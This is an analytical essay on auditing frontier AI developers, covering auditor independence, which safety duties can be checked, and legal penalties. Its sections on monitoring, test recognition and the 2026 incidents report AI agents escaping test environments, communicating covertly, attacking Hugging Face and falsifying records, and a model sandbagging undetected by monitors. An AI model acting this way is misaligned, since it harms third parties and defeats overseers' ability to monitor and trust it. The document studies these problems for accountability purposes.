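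Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, do not allow a finding to be redacted simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This rule guards against publishing office rumours. Apollo can still use an employee's tip to decide where to look, and tips expose more workplace fraud than auditors do. The approved list is a greater obstacle, because an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly will hesitate if the company must be told about the conversation first.

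### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it forbids tying payment to the audit's results. Under these rules, an auditor can still hope that a favorable report will get her hired again next year. The Act does not require developers to change auditors periodically, and it lacks the random assignment and central payment that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

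An auditor may also do other business with the developer it audits. Accenture, a consulting firm, is one of Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. SB 315 does not define "financial interest", so it is uncertain whether this partnership would disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic in Illinois. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, for example holding no equity in the company.

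The prospect of a deal can create a similar conflict, because an assessor that hopes to sell itself to a developer has a strong reason to please it, even before either owns a share in the other. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. If the report is accurate, Goodfire has shown some independence.

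Nonprofits that accept no fee are less exposed to this pressure, and Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. But they still need the developer's permission for access. Losing that access could harm an organisation that exists to study frontier models as much as losing a client harms an accounting firm.

Two further efforts aim to make auditors more trustworthy. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has drawn up minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, but these bind only those who adopt them. In California, the bill AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. The register would help regulators keep track of complaints about an auditor, but it would not establish that the auditor knows how to audit a frontier developer.

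### Whether the profession exists

SB 315 requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have developed such standards over decades, but AI companies say that basic questions are still open for frontier AI safety. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations, and according to Tom's Guide, Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the rules on access, reporting and funding.

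Specialist AI evaluators or accounting and consulting firms could do the audits. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo know how to test models, but they are small and have little history of auditing compliance. Accounting and consulting firms know how to examine a company's controls but must hire people who understand AI. Illinois allows for both, because an auditor can show competence partly through experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Accenture is combining the two kinds of expertise by having Faculty, its specialist AI business, lead its Anthropic work.

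Even a capable team of evaluators may be too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would leave something unreviewed. He compares them unfavourably with the resident teams of examiners at large banks, a model Anthropic had cited.

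Advocates of auditing reply that the shortage is temporary and partly caused by the companies. Evaluators have long complained that companies' reluctance to share information limits them more than a lack of skill does. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have often seen only the final version of a model shortly before release, whereas incidents like the one at Hugging Face arise much earlier. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it uses the model. Checking this takes access and patience more than new science. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument does not depend on who makes it.

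The delay until 2028 also leaves time to train specialists. When the bill passed, MultiState estimated that the field had roughly a year and a half to build expertise. If the law covers eight developers, and each annual audit occupies ten specialists for six months, the audits would take only 40 person-years of work a year. It will be harder to find specialists who are good enough for a frontier developer to want to hire them but are willing to work for an auditor instead.

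New York City's bias audits of hiring software showed that a legal requirement guarantees demand for audits, but not for good ones. Illinois developers could choose the cheapest auditor who meets the statutory conditions. That may become harder by 2028 if the evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI publish enough about their methods for outsiders to recognise a superficial audit.

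## Which AI safety obligations an auditor can check

The table ranks seven safety duties of AI developers roughly from easiest to hardest to check. Some come from the law and others from developers' own frameworks. Audits under the Illinois law do not begin until 2028, so nobody can calculate detection rates yet. The ratings are judgements based on who holds the evidence and how easily a developer could hide or dispute it.

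| Duty | Main evidence | Who controls the evidence | Chance of detecting a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on time | The document and dated copies of it | Anyone can keep a copy | High |
| Report an incident within the deadline | The agency's receipt; internal messages and logs | The agency holds the receipt, the developer the rest | High for a late report; low for an incident that only insiders know about |
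| Run a required test before release | Results, computing records, an outside tester's files | Usually the developer | Middling; high if an outsider ran the test |
| Secure model weights as stated | Access settings, logs, trial break-ins | The developer | Middling |
| Monitor the internal use of models | Live monitoring systems, records of what models did | The developer | Low from documents; middling with access to the systems |
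| Test dangerous capabilities well enough | Test design, results, the auditor's own tests | Mostly the developer | Low, except for gross failures |
| Have safeguards that suffice | Attempts to defeat them, incidents | Partly the developer; some of it does not exist yet | Low, except for gross failures |

### Dates and deadlines

An auditor can check that a framework is public without special access, and can detect unannounced changes by comparing the current text with older copies in a web archive. She needs judgement only to decide whether a change was material enough to require a published justification.

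Incident reports are harder to check because the developer controls one end of the deadline. The agency records when a report arrives, but the 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a reportable incident has happened. The evidence of that is in engineers' messages, alerts and logs. An auditor who can read them would catch a developer that understood the problem on Monday and reported it on Friday. (The Illinois audit won't cover this deadline, so another examiner would have to do it.)

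A developer that wants to hide an incident can leave it out of every file it shows an auditor, or claim that nobody had realised how serious it was. A developer that rarely looks for incidents may never trigger the deadline for reporting them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that Anthropic reported incidents from its own testing that had at first gone undetected.

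### Tests and stolen models

A developer that has run a promised test should have the results, a record of the computing power the test used and probably some messages about the score. An auditor can ask for these and check whether they agree. Forging all of them is much harder than falsely stating on a form that the test was run, but the developer controls every item unless an outside laboratory ran the test. The developer could also have tested an early version of the model and released a more capable one.

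*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that auditors repeat a sample of a company's tests and use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. Repeating a test can confirm its score but not when the company first ran it, so a developer that skipped a test before release could run it a week afterward and backdate the record.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Suppose a developer says that only 50 employees can copy the weights, and only with a colleague's approval. An auditor can check this claim against the access settings and logs. She can also try to break in, though Charnock and colleagues point out that this may require working on the company's live systems. Security audits are already an established business.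 *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Anthropic holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an information security standard.

The developer could still show the auditor a well-guarded system and not mention a second copy of the weights that researchers use for experiments. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can miss such gaps even when nobody intends to deceive. A company may protect its public service carefully but leave its training systems or stored weights exposed, and an auditor who examines only the public service will assess it correctly but miss the larger risk.

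Deep access creates a security risk because attackers can also steal from the auditor's computers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. METR (2026) describes two near-misses of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. Developers therefore have a good reason to limit what auditors can take away, though a dishonest developer can use it as an excuse. Auditors can see more without taking data away if they work in the developer's offices on its laptops.

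### Monitoring what models do inside the company

Developers use their most capable models internally to write code, run experiments and help train other models, often with few people watching. They use monitors, often AI models themselves, to read records of what these models do and flag anything suspicious. Monitoring prevents harm only if it covers the activity, detects the problem and alerts someone in time. Suppose a company monitors 95% of its models' activity, its monitors detect 80% of the harmful actions they cover, and staff review 75% of the resulting alerts in time. The company then stops 57% of harmful actions (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75), but it could truthfully report that it monitors 95% of activity.

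Coverage figures can also mislead if they leave out a whole kind of activity. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI put the share of unmonitored traffic below 0.1%, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor who checked only the calculation would have found nothing wrong.

The auditor needs access to the live monitoring system, so that she can feed it examples of forbidden behaviour and see which ones reach a human reviewer. She should also find out what the monitors can read. In research by METR, average catch rates rose from 52% to 80% when monitors could see a model's reasoning as well as its actions. But a developer could exempt some activity from monitoring after she leaves, and even an honest developer may change its systems so often that her findings are out of date within weeks.

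### Tests and safeguards that have to be good enough

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help carry out a serious cyberattack, and the model fails. Either the model lacks the ability, or the testers asked in the wrong way, gave it poor tools or stopped too early. An auditor can tell which only by trying harder herself. She needs a version of the model without its safeguards, plenty of computing power, and skill at drawing out what a model can do.

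If an auditor finds a problem that the developer's test missed, she has strong evidence that the test was too weak. If she finds nothing either, the test may have been good, or both of them may have missed something. The developer can also hide how it chose the test. For example, it could consider three tests and pick the one its model was most likely to pass. Its results would be accurate and its report impressive. Checking the scores would not reveal the other two tests, though the auditor might learn about them from an employee or an old message.

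Safeguards are harder still to judge because they must hold against people who have not attacked yet. An auditor can prove that a safeguard has a weakness by getting past it once, but failed attempts only limit how often similar attempts are likely to succeed. If she makes 100 attempts and all of them fail, she can be fairly confident that such attempts succeed less than 3% of the time, because at a 3% success rate all 100 would fail only about 5% of the time (0.97^100). If users make 10,000 similar attempts, up to 300 could still succeed. Attackers may also use methods that she didn't think of.

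Even if an auditor knew the exact success rate, she would need a standard to compare it with, and experts may disagree about whether 1% is acceptable. Only a gross failure, such as having no safeguards at all, would be beyond dispute. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking a company's technical staff whether they expect current methods for controlling models to work in three, six and twelve months. An auditor could learn a lot from the answers, although an engineer's doubts alone would not prove that a company had broken a rule.

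### When a model recognises the test

A passed test is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test, because it may behave differently in real use. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the emissions test, but a model can learn to recognise tests during training without anybody intending it.

Charnock and colleagues cite a measurement of how often o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. The share of cases in which it did so rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of its training. This doesn't show that the model behaved better in those cases, and the measurement excludes any case in which it recognised a test but didn't write that down.

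Evidence from 2026 suggests that monitoring may not solve the problem. OpenAI found that its model Astra, when prompted, could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. The result is not evidence that Astra does this unprompted. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model known as Hacker-Opus, although it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An auditor who relied on those tests would have misjudged the model, whether or not it recognised that it was being tested.

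Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models and passes all the safe ones. Ten dangerous models pass alongside 900 safe ones, so about 1% of the models that pass are dangerous. If half of the dangerous models can detect the test and behave safely during it, 55 dangerous models pass and the share rises to about 6%. A model that passes is then more than five times as likely to be dangerous, even though the developer ran the test honestly and the auditor confirmed every result.

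Auditors can partly avoid the problem of models recognising tests by examining records of real use. They can also test versions of the model saved during training. Charnock and colleagues cite an argument by Apollo Research that a model may show signs of scheming halfway through training and later learn to leave them out of its written reasoning. Testing only the finished model would miss those earlier signs. But saved versions and training records are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so an auditor is unlikely to get them without a strong legal right to them or the developer's consent.

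### Turning a promise into a checklist

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which examines whether a company follows its own framework, from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. They recommend that companies voluntarily commission compliance reviews from outsiders. A compliance review avoids some of the hardest questions, but the reviewer still has to know what the company promised. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's framework said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions about a model. Anthropic could not violate that sentence, whether or not it consulted experts. Homewood and colleagues suggest specifying the conditions under which the company must consult an expert.

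They also suggest turning broad promises into controls that a reviewer can mark "yes" or "no". In one example, the goal is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) accurate after a model's release. The controls include naming two employees to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release.

This turns an adequacy duty into several procedure duties. A reviewer is more likely to notice a missed meeting than a weak argument, and less likely to accuse a compliant company. However, a company could do everything on the list and its safety case could still be wrong.

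How much a review can detect also depends on its sources, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four groups:

- structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how a company means to govern itself;
- procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, record how it carries out its policies;
- operational sources, such as staff interviews and observation of daily work, reveal whether people follow the procedures;
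- technical sources, such as system logs and the reviewer's own tests, allow a direct check on models and safeguards.

The cheapest review described uses only structural sources, and the company announces only that it took place. A reviewer could discover whether the company has a safety officer, but not whether engineers routinely ignore that person. The most thorough version uses all four groups of sources, takes place every year and includes a published summary. One of the four largest accounting firms would carry it out with outside experts.

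Interviews work only if employees talk. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons they may not, including fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements and a belief that nothing will change. Employees who own shares may also stay silent because they could lose a lot of money if a finding delays a release. Private interviews, anonymous reporting and protection for whistleblowers can help.

### How much assurance an audit gives

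Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit. They call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Remote access to versions of one system, plus limited internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
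| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to key systems, safety documents and staff | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, processes and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

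They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

The audits available first are therefore the least suited to deterring deliberate violations. Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes, careless practices and some cherry-picked results, but they are less likely to detect fraud. An AAL-2 auditor explicitly assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her, but a company that skimps on testing to save money has a strong incentive to deceive her.

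AAL-2 can still deter a dishonest company. More people have to cooperate to deceive an auditor who stays for months, repeats tests and interviews staff in several departments than to deceive one who tests a model remotely for three weeks, and any of them might talk. A manager who could have hidden a skipped test alone may decide that hiding it is too risky if five colleagues have to lie about it.

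### Chips can be counted

An auditor can check whether computer chips are where a developer says they are much more easily than she can judge the quality of a test. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 AI chips at a data centre but has moved 1,000 elsewhere. An inspector who picks 300 serial numbers at random from the declared list and asks to see those chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300). Her conclusion does not depend on an expert's opinion, and a colleague can check the same serial numbers the next day.

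An auditor who counts a developer's chips still doesn't know what they are doing, or whether the developer rents others that it never declared. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine how a company has used its computing power, though they consider this kind of accounting technically difficult. If the records account for only 80% of the chips' capacity, the rest may have been idle or used for a secret training run. METR has found that developers differ in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power, so gaps in the records may also be due to poor bookkeeping.

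### The first two embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers let evaluators work inside the company continuously, with the same access as the company's own risk assessment staff or senior alignment researchers. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and take serious concerns to a named senior employee and, if necessary, to the board. The American nuclear regulator already stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

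The main advantage for detection is that an evaluator can follow up. If a document says that staff review every alert within a day, she can look at the queue, ask the person responsible why 40 alerts are a week old, and come back the next month. During a long stay, however, she may grow friendly with the people she assesses. Charnock et al. suggest having colleagues outside the company review her findings.

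In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its system for monitoring AI agents and found previously unknown weaknesses. This is direct evidence that an outsider with enough access can find problems in internal monitoring that the developer has missed, though such problems are not necessarily violations.

The second followed the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes. They found that about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

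The investigators could request records from OpenAI but could not retrieve them from its systems themselves. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited them back and provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They estimate that the final set contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main communication channel. OpenAI cooperated, but a company with something to hide could have provided only the first 285 transcripts.

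The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. The agents had falsified parts of some records. The investigators found such passages in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and easy to spot. Auditors usually worry that a company's staff will forge records, but here the agents had falsified them, so the company may have been as much at risk of being misled as the investigators.

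Six days was also far too short to read everything, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The agents made mistakes that the humans did not notice for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had given a misleading account. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

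The two sides had agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. The report is therefore good evidence about the agents but weak evidence about whether OpenAI had met its obligations.

METR also did not have complete freedom to report, because OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR notes otherwise in the report. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

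### Who discovered the incidents of 2026

The year's known incidents give a rough idea of who notices failures. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had suffered a break-in. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In August, according to Charnock and colleagues, NPR reported that a Meta model had compromised another company's systems during testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute published its own incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing.

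None of these incidents first became public through a compliance audit. This is weak evidence against audits, because no law yet required them. METR's work at Anthropic found weaknesses rather than an incident, and its investigation at OpenAI began after the attack was public. The organisation that announces an incident did not always discover it, and the list omits incidents that nobody discovered.

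Some of OpenAI's employees knew about part of the problem before the attack. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised ways of communicating since at least May. An evaluator who talked to these researchers in June might have heard about this a month before the break-in, though she might not have recognised how serious it was.

Break-ins are also easier for outsiders to discover than most violations, because the victim has its own logs and a strong reason to read them. If a developer runs a cheaper test than it promised, or lets more employees copy its weights than it claims, there may be no victim for years. Unless an employee speaks up, an auditor may be the only outsider who could notice.

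## Whether violations by AI developers can be punished

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state is suing under its law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. California also has a law for frontier AI developers, SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside that law's rules on disclosure and enforcement.

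Part of the reason is probably an amendment made before SB 53 passed. It narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered the attack. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor such models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information.

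Even a perfect audit cannot lead to a penalty if the conduct it uncovers breaks no rule. If the conduct does break a rule, a penalty still requires clear wording in the rule, proof of the violation and an authority that will act. The penalty deters only if it is large enough to matter to the company.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves and may change.

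Anthropic's framework used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate, but a new version in February 2026 dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If it now trains a model that the old version would have required it to pause, an auditor who compares its conduct with the current framework will find no violation.

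Revising a framework does not excuse a company's earlier violations of it. If a developer skips a promised test on 5 March and deletes the promise on 20 March, it has still broken the framework that applied on 5 March, and anyone who kept a dated copy can show this. Companies can also have good reasons for revisions. A company may learn that a test it promised two years ago no longer reveals anything useful, and a law that prohibited changing the promise would make it waste time on that test.

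Revising a promise can also damage a company's reputation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, has warned that many of them are "quietly walking back" safety commitments, KQED reports. A company that has to publish and justify each material change can't walk back its commitments so quietly. But the threat of a fine also gives it a reason to promise little or to word its promises vaguely.

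### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early accusation under SB 53 depended on how a framework was interpreted. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

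OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing a model without these safeguards. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model.

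OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. But it had no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release if it was unclear. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, did not find the wording ambiguous.

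To win such a case, the state would have to persuade a court that the framework required the safeguards for every model with high cybersecurity risk. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading instead, the state would have to prove that the model was autonomous enough to need them, which is a matter for experts. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and could arguably treat a framework the same way. But judges are reluctant to penalize someone for breaking an unclear rule. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

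The dispute would have been easier to settle if an auditor had asked OpenAI in January which models needed the extra safeguards and recorded the answer. If OpenAI had mentioned autonomy then, its later explanation would be more credible, but if it had not, the state would have evidence that the company changed its interpretation once the rule became inconvenient. The auditor could have asked this without knowing how to measure autonomy.

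### When a broken promise is also a false statement

Bans on false statements make revisable frameworks look less toothless. SB 53 forbids developers to mislead the public about whether they comply with their frameworks. Illinois will have a similar ban from January 2027, a year before its audits begin, according to the National Law Review. A company may therefore choose what to promise, but it can't claim to keep a promise it is breaking. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, considers this a very low bar because a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary.

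The same reasoning can apply to statements outside a framework. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but failed to comply with its own internal policies. The claim is based on California's general law on business practices, so the state can rely on OpenAI's public assurances even if SB 53 doesn't cover the attack itself.

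A ban on false statements works best for statements of fact. "We ran this test before release" is true or false, and an auditor can look for the results. "We will pause if the risk becomes too great" is harder to call false, because the company may have meant it at the time. "Our safeguards are appropriate" is mostly an opinion. The legislature also exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could argue that its reading of the framework met this standard, even if a court preferred the Midas Project's.

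So the bans help most where an auditor can already detect violations fairly well. They can also make poor testing easier to punish if the company has described the testing in detail. The state may then only have to prove that the company used a weaker version of the model than it claimed, rather than that the test was inadequate.

### Getting the evidence

These laws provide for civil penalties, so a state ordinarily has to show only that a violation is more likely than not. This standard of proof is lower than in the criminal courts, where most of the Indonesian auditors' findings would have failed, but the developer still holds most of the evidence.

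California announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September 2026. Around the end of that month, it served the company with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesman says the company has cooperated constructively and will continue to do so (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

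The state also writes in the complaint that OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 cases in which agents slipped out of its control during tests. IBTimes UK points out that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Outsiders cannot easily tell how serious they were or whether there were others.

An audit completed before the attack could have given the state a better starting point for its lawsuit. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from the test environment. An auditor's dated notes could help show whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. The state can also obtain documents through the lawsuit, but that may take years, and the state has to know roughly what to ask for.

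Employees can tell the Attorney General's office what to ask for, and the office has publicly invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. But SB 53 protects only whistleblowers who are employees in critical safety roles, which leaves out thousands of junior and mid-level staff, temporary workers and outside partners, according to the San Francisco Public Press. It also covers only a narrow range of problems. An engineer who notices that a colleague has backdated a test record may not know whether the law covers her or the problem, and she risks her job if she guesses wrong. Employees who are protected can sue over retaliation themselves. The Illinois ban on retaliation also covers contractors, according to Mondaq.

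### Who can act, and who has acted

Only the state attorney general can seek penalties under the Illinois law. Neither that law nor its counterparts in California and New York lets private citizens other than whistleblowers sue over a violation. If the attorney general is too busy or not interested, no one else can enforce the duties in these laws.

So far the attorneys general have actively pursued AI developers, though mostly under older laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT facilitated self-harm and violence. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harms from its chatbot when California filed its own suit. The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed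 to report a user's violent activity before a school shooting (AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026)). OpenAI denies responsibility for such crimes and says that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

In September a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The White House Accord is voluntary, so it adds no power to punish anyone. But if a company falsely told the public that it followed the Accord, the state could try to treat that as a deceptive business practice.

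The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from developers and fine those that withhold them, so it can use fines to obtain evidence as well as to punish violations.

Most of the state lawsuits concern events the public could see, such as a break-in, a shooting or a suicide, which create victims, headlines and political pressure. A developer that quietly runs a weaker test than it promised creates none of these unless something goes wrong. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor guide to how likely an attorney general is to act on an auditor's report of a skipped test. That likelihood could be much lower, especially if the case would depend on experts who disagree.

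The chance of punishment could also be higher for simple violations. A missing framework takes little time to prove, and an attorney general might welcome an easy case. But small cases compete with larger ones for the same lawyers' time, as New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law suggests.

### What the maximum fines can deter

The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Legislators had reduced it from $10 million. In Illinois the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, though an alert on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, gives only the $3 million figure. The New York governor's office announced the same two amounts when she signed that state's law in December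 2025. The EU's limit for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

California and Florida are suing OpenAI under general laws that carry much smaller penalties per violation. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant and Florida seeks up to $10,000, PPC Land (2026) reports.

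The last column of the table shows the largest gain that each fine would deter if a violator had a 3% chance of paying it, as in the original safety-testing example. The EU figure assumes a company with a turnover of $20 billion, and all the figures leave out losses other than the fine.

| Law | Maximum fine | Gain deterred at a 3% chance |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $30,000 |
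| Illinois and New York, first violation | $1 million | $30,000 |
| Illinois and New York, later violations | $3 million | $90,000 |
| EU, AI Act | 3% of turnover, here $600 million | $18 million |
| California, unfair competition | $2,500 per violation and defendant | $75 |
| Florida, deceptive practices | $10,000 per violation | $300 |

Turnover measures the company's size, but not what it gains from a violation. Suppose the same company expects a new model to earn $500 million in profit a year, and could release it two weeks earlier by skipping a test. It would gain about $19 million. With a 3% chance of punishment, the EU's fine deters gains of up to $18 million, so the company would skip the test. With a 4% chance, the fine would deter gains of up to $24 million and the company would run the test. The Illinois maximum of $3 million would fail even if punishment were certain, because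 it is less than a sixth of the gain.

Other violations are far less profitable. The missed filing in the earlier example saved the firm only $200,000, so a $3 million fine deters it if the chance of paying is above about 7%, which is plausible for a missing document. The American fines are therefore better suited to enforcing disclosure duties than expensive safety work. California's old maximum of $10 million would not have changed this much, because at a 3% chance of paying it would have deterred gains of only up to $300,000, which is tiny compared with two weeks of sales.

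The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If a developer skipped 20 promised tests and the court counted each one separately, the Illinois maximum would be $58 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other 19). A 3% chance of that penalty would deter the developer if skipping the tests gained it up to $1.74 million. If the court treated the 20 skipped tests as one failure to follow the framework, the maximum would be $1 million.

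The number of violations a court counts matters even more when the fine for each is small. If a court counted 80 incidents against each of the two OpenAI companies named in the California suit, each company's fine would be $200,000 (80 × $2,500). If it instead counted one million users who had each read a misleading statement, each company's fine would be $2.5 billion. No court has decided how to count violations in this case, or whether OpenAI broke the law. A company can't be sure which figure it faces, so a cautious one may take more care than the statutory amounts suggest.

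### Giving up profits and stopping work

California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. This ties the penalty to the gain, but on its own it deters little. A company with a 3% chance of having to return a $19 million gain expects to lose about $570,000 and keep the rest. Having to return the profit removes the whole incentive only if the company is certain to be caught, so a court needs to add a fine.

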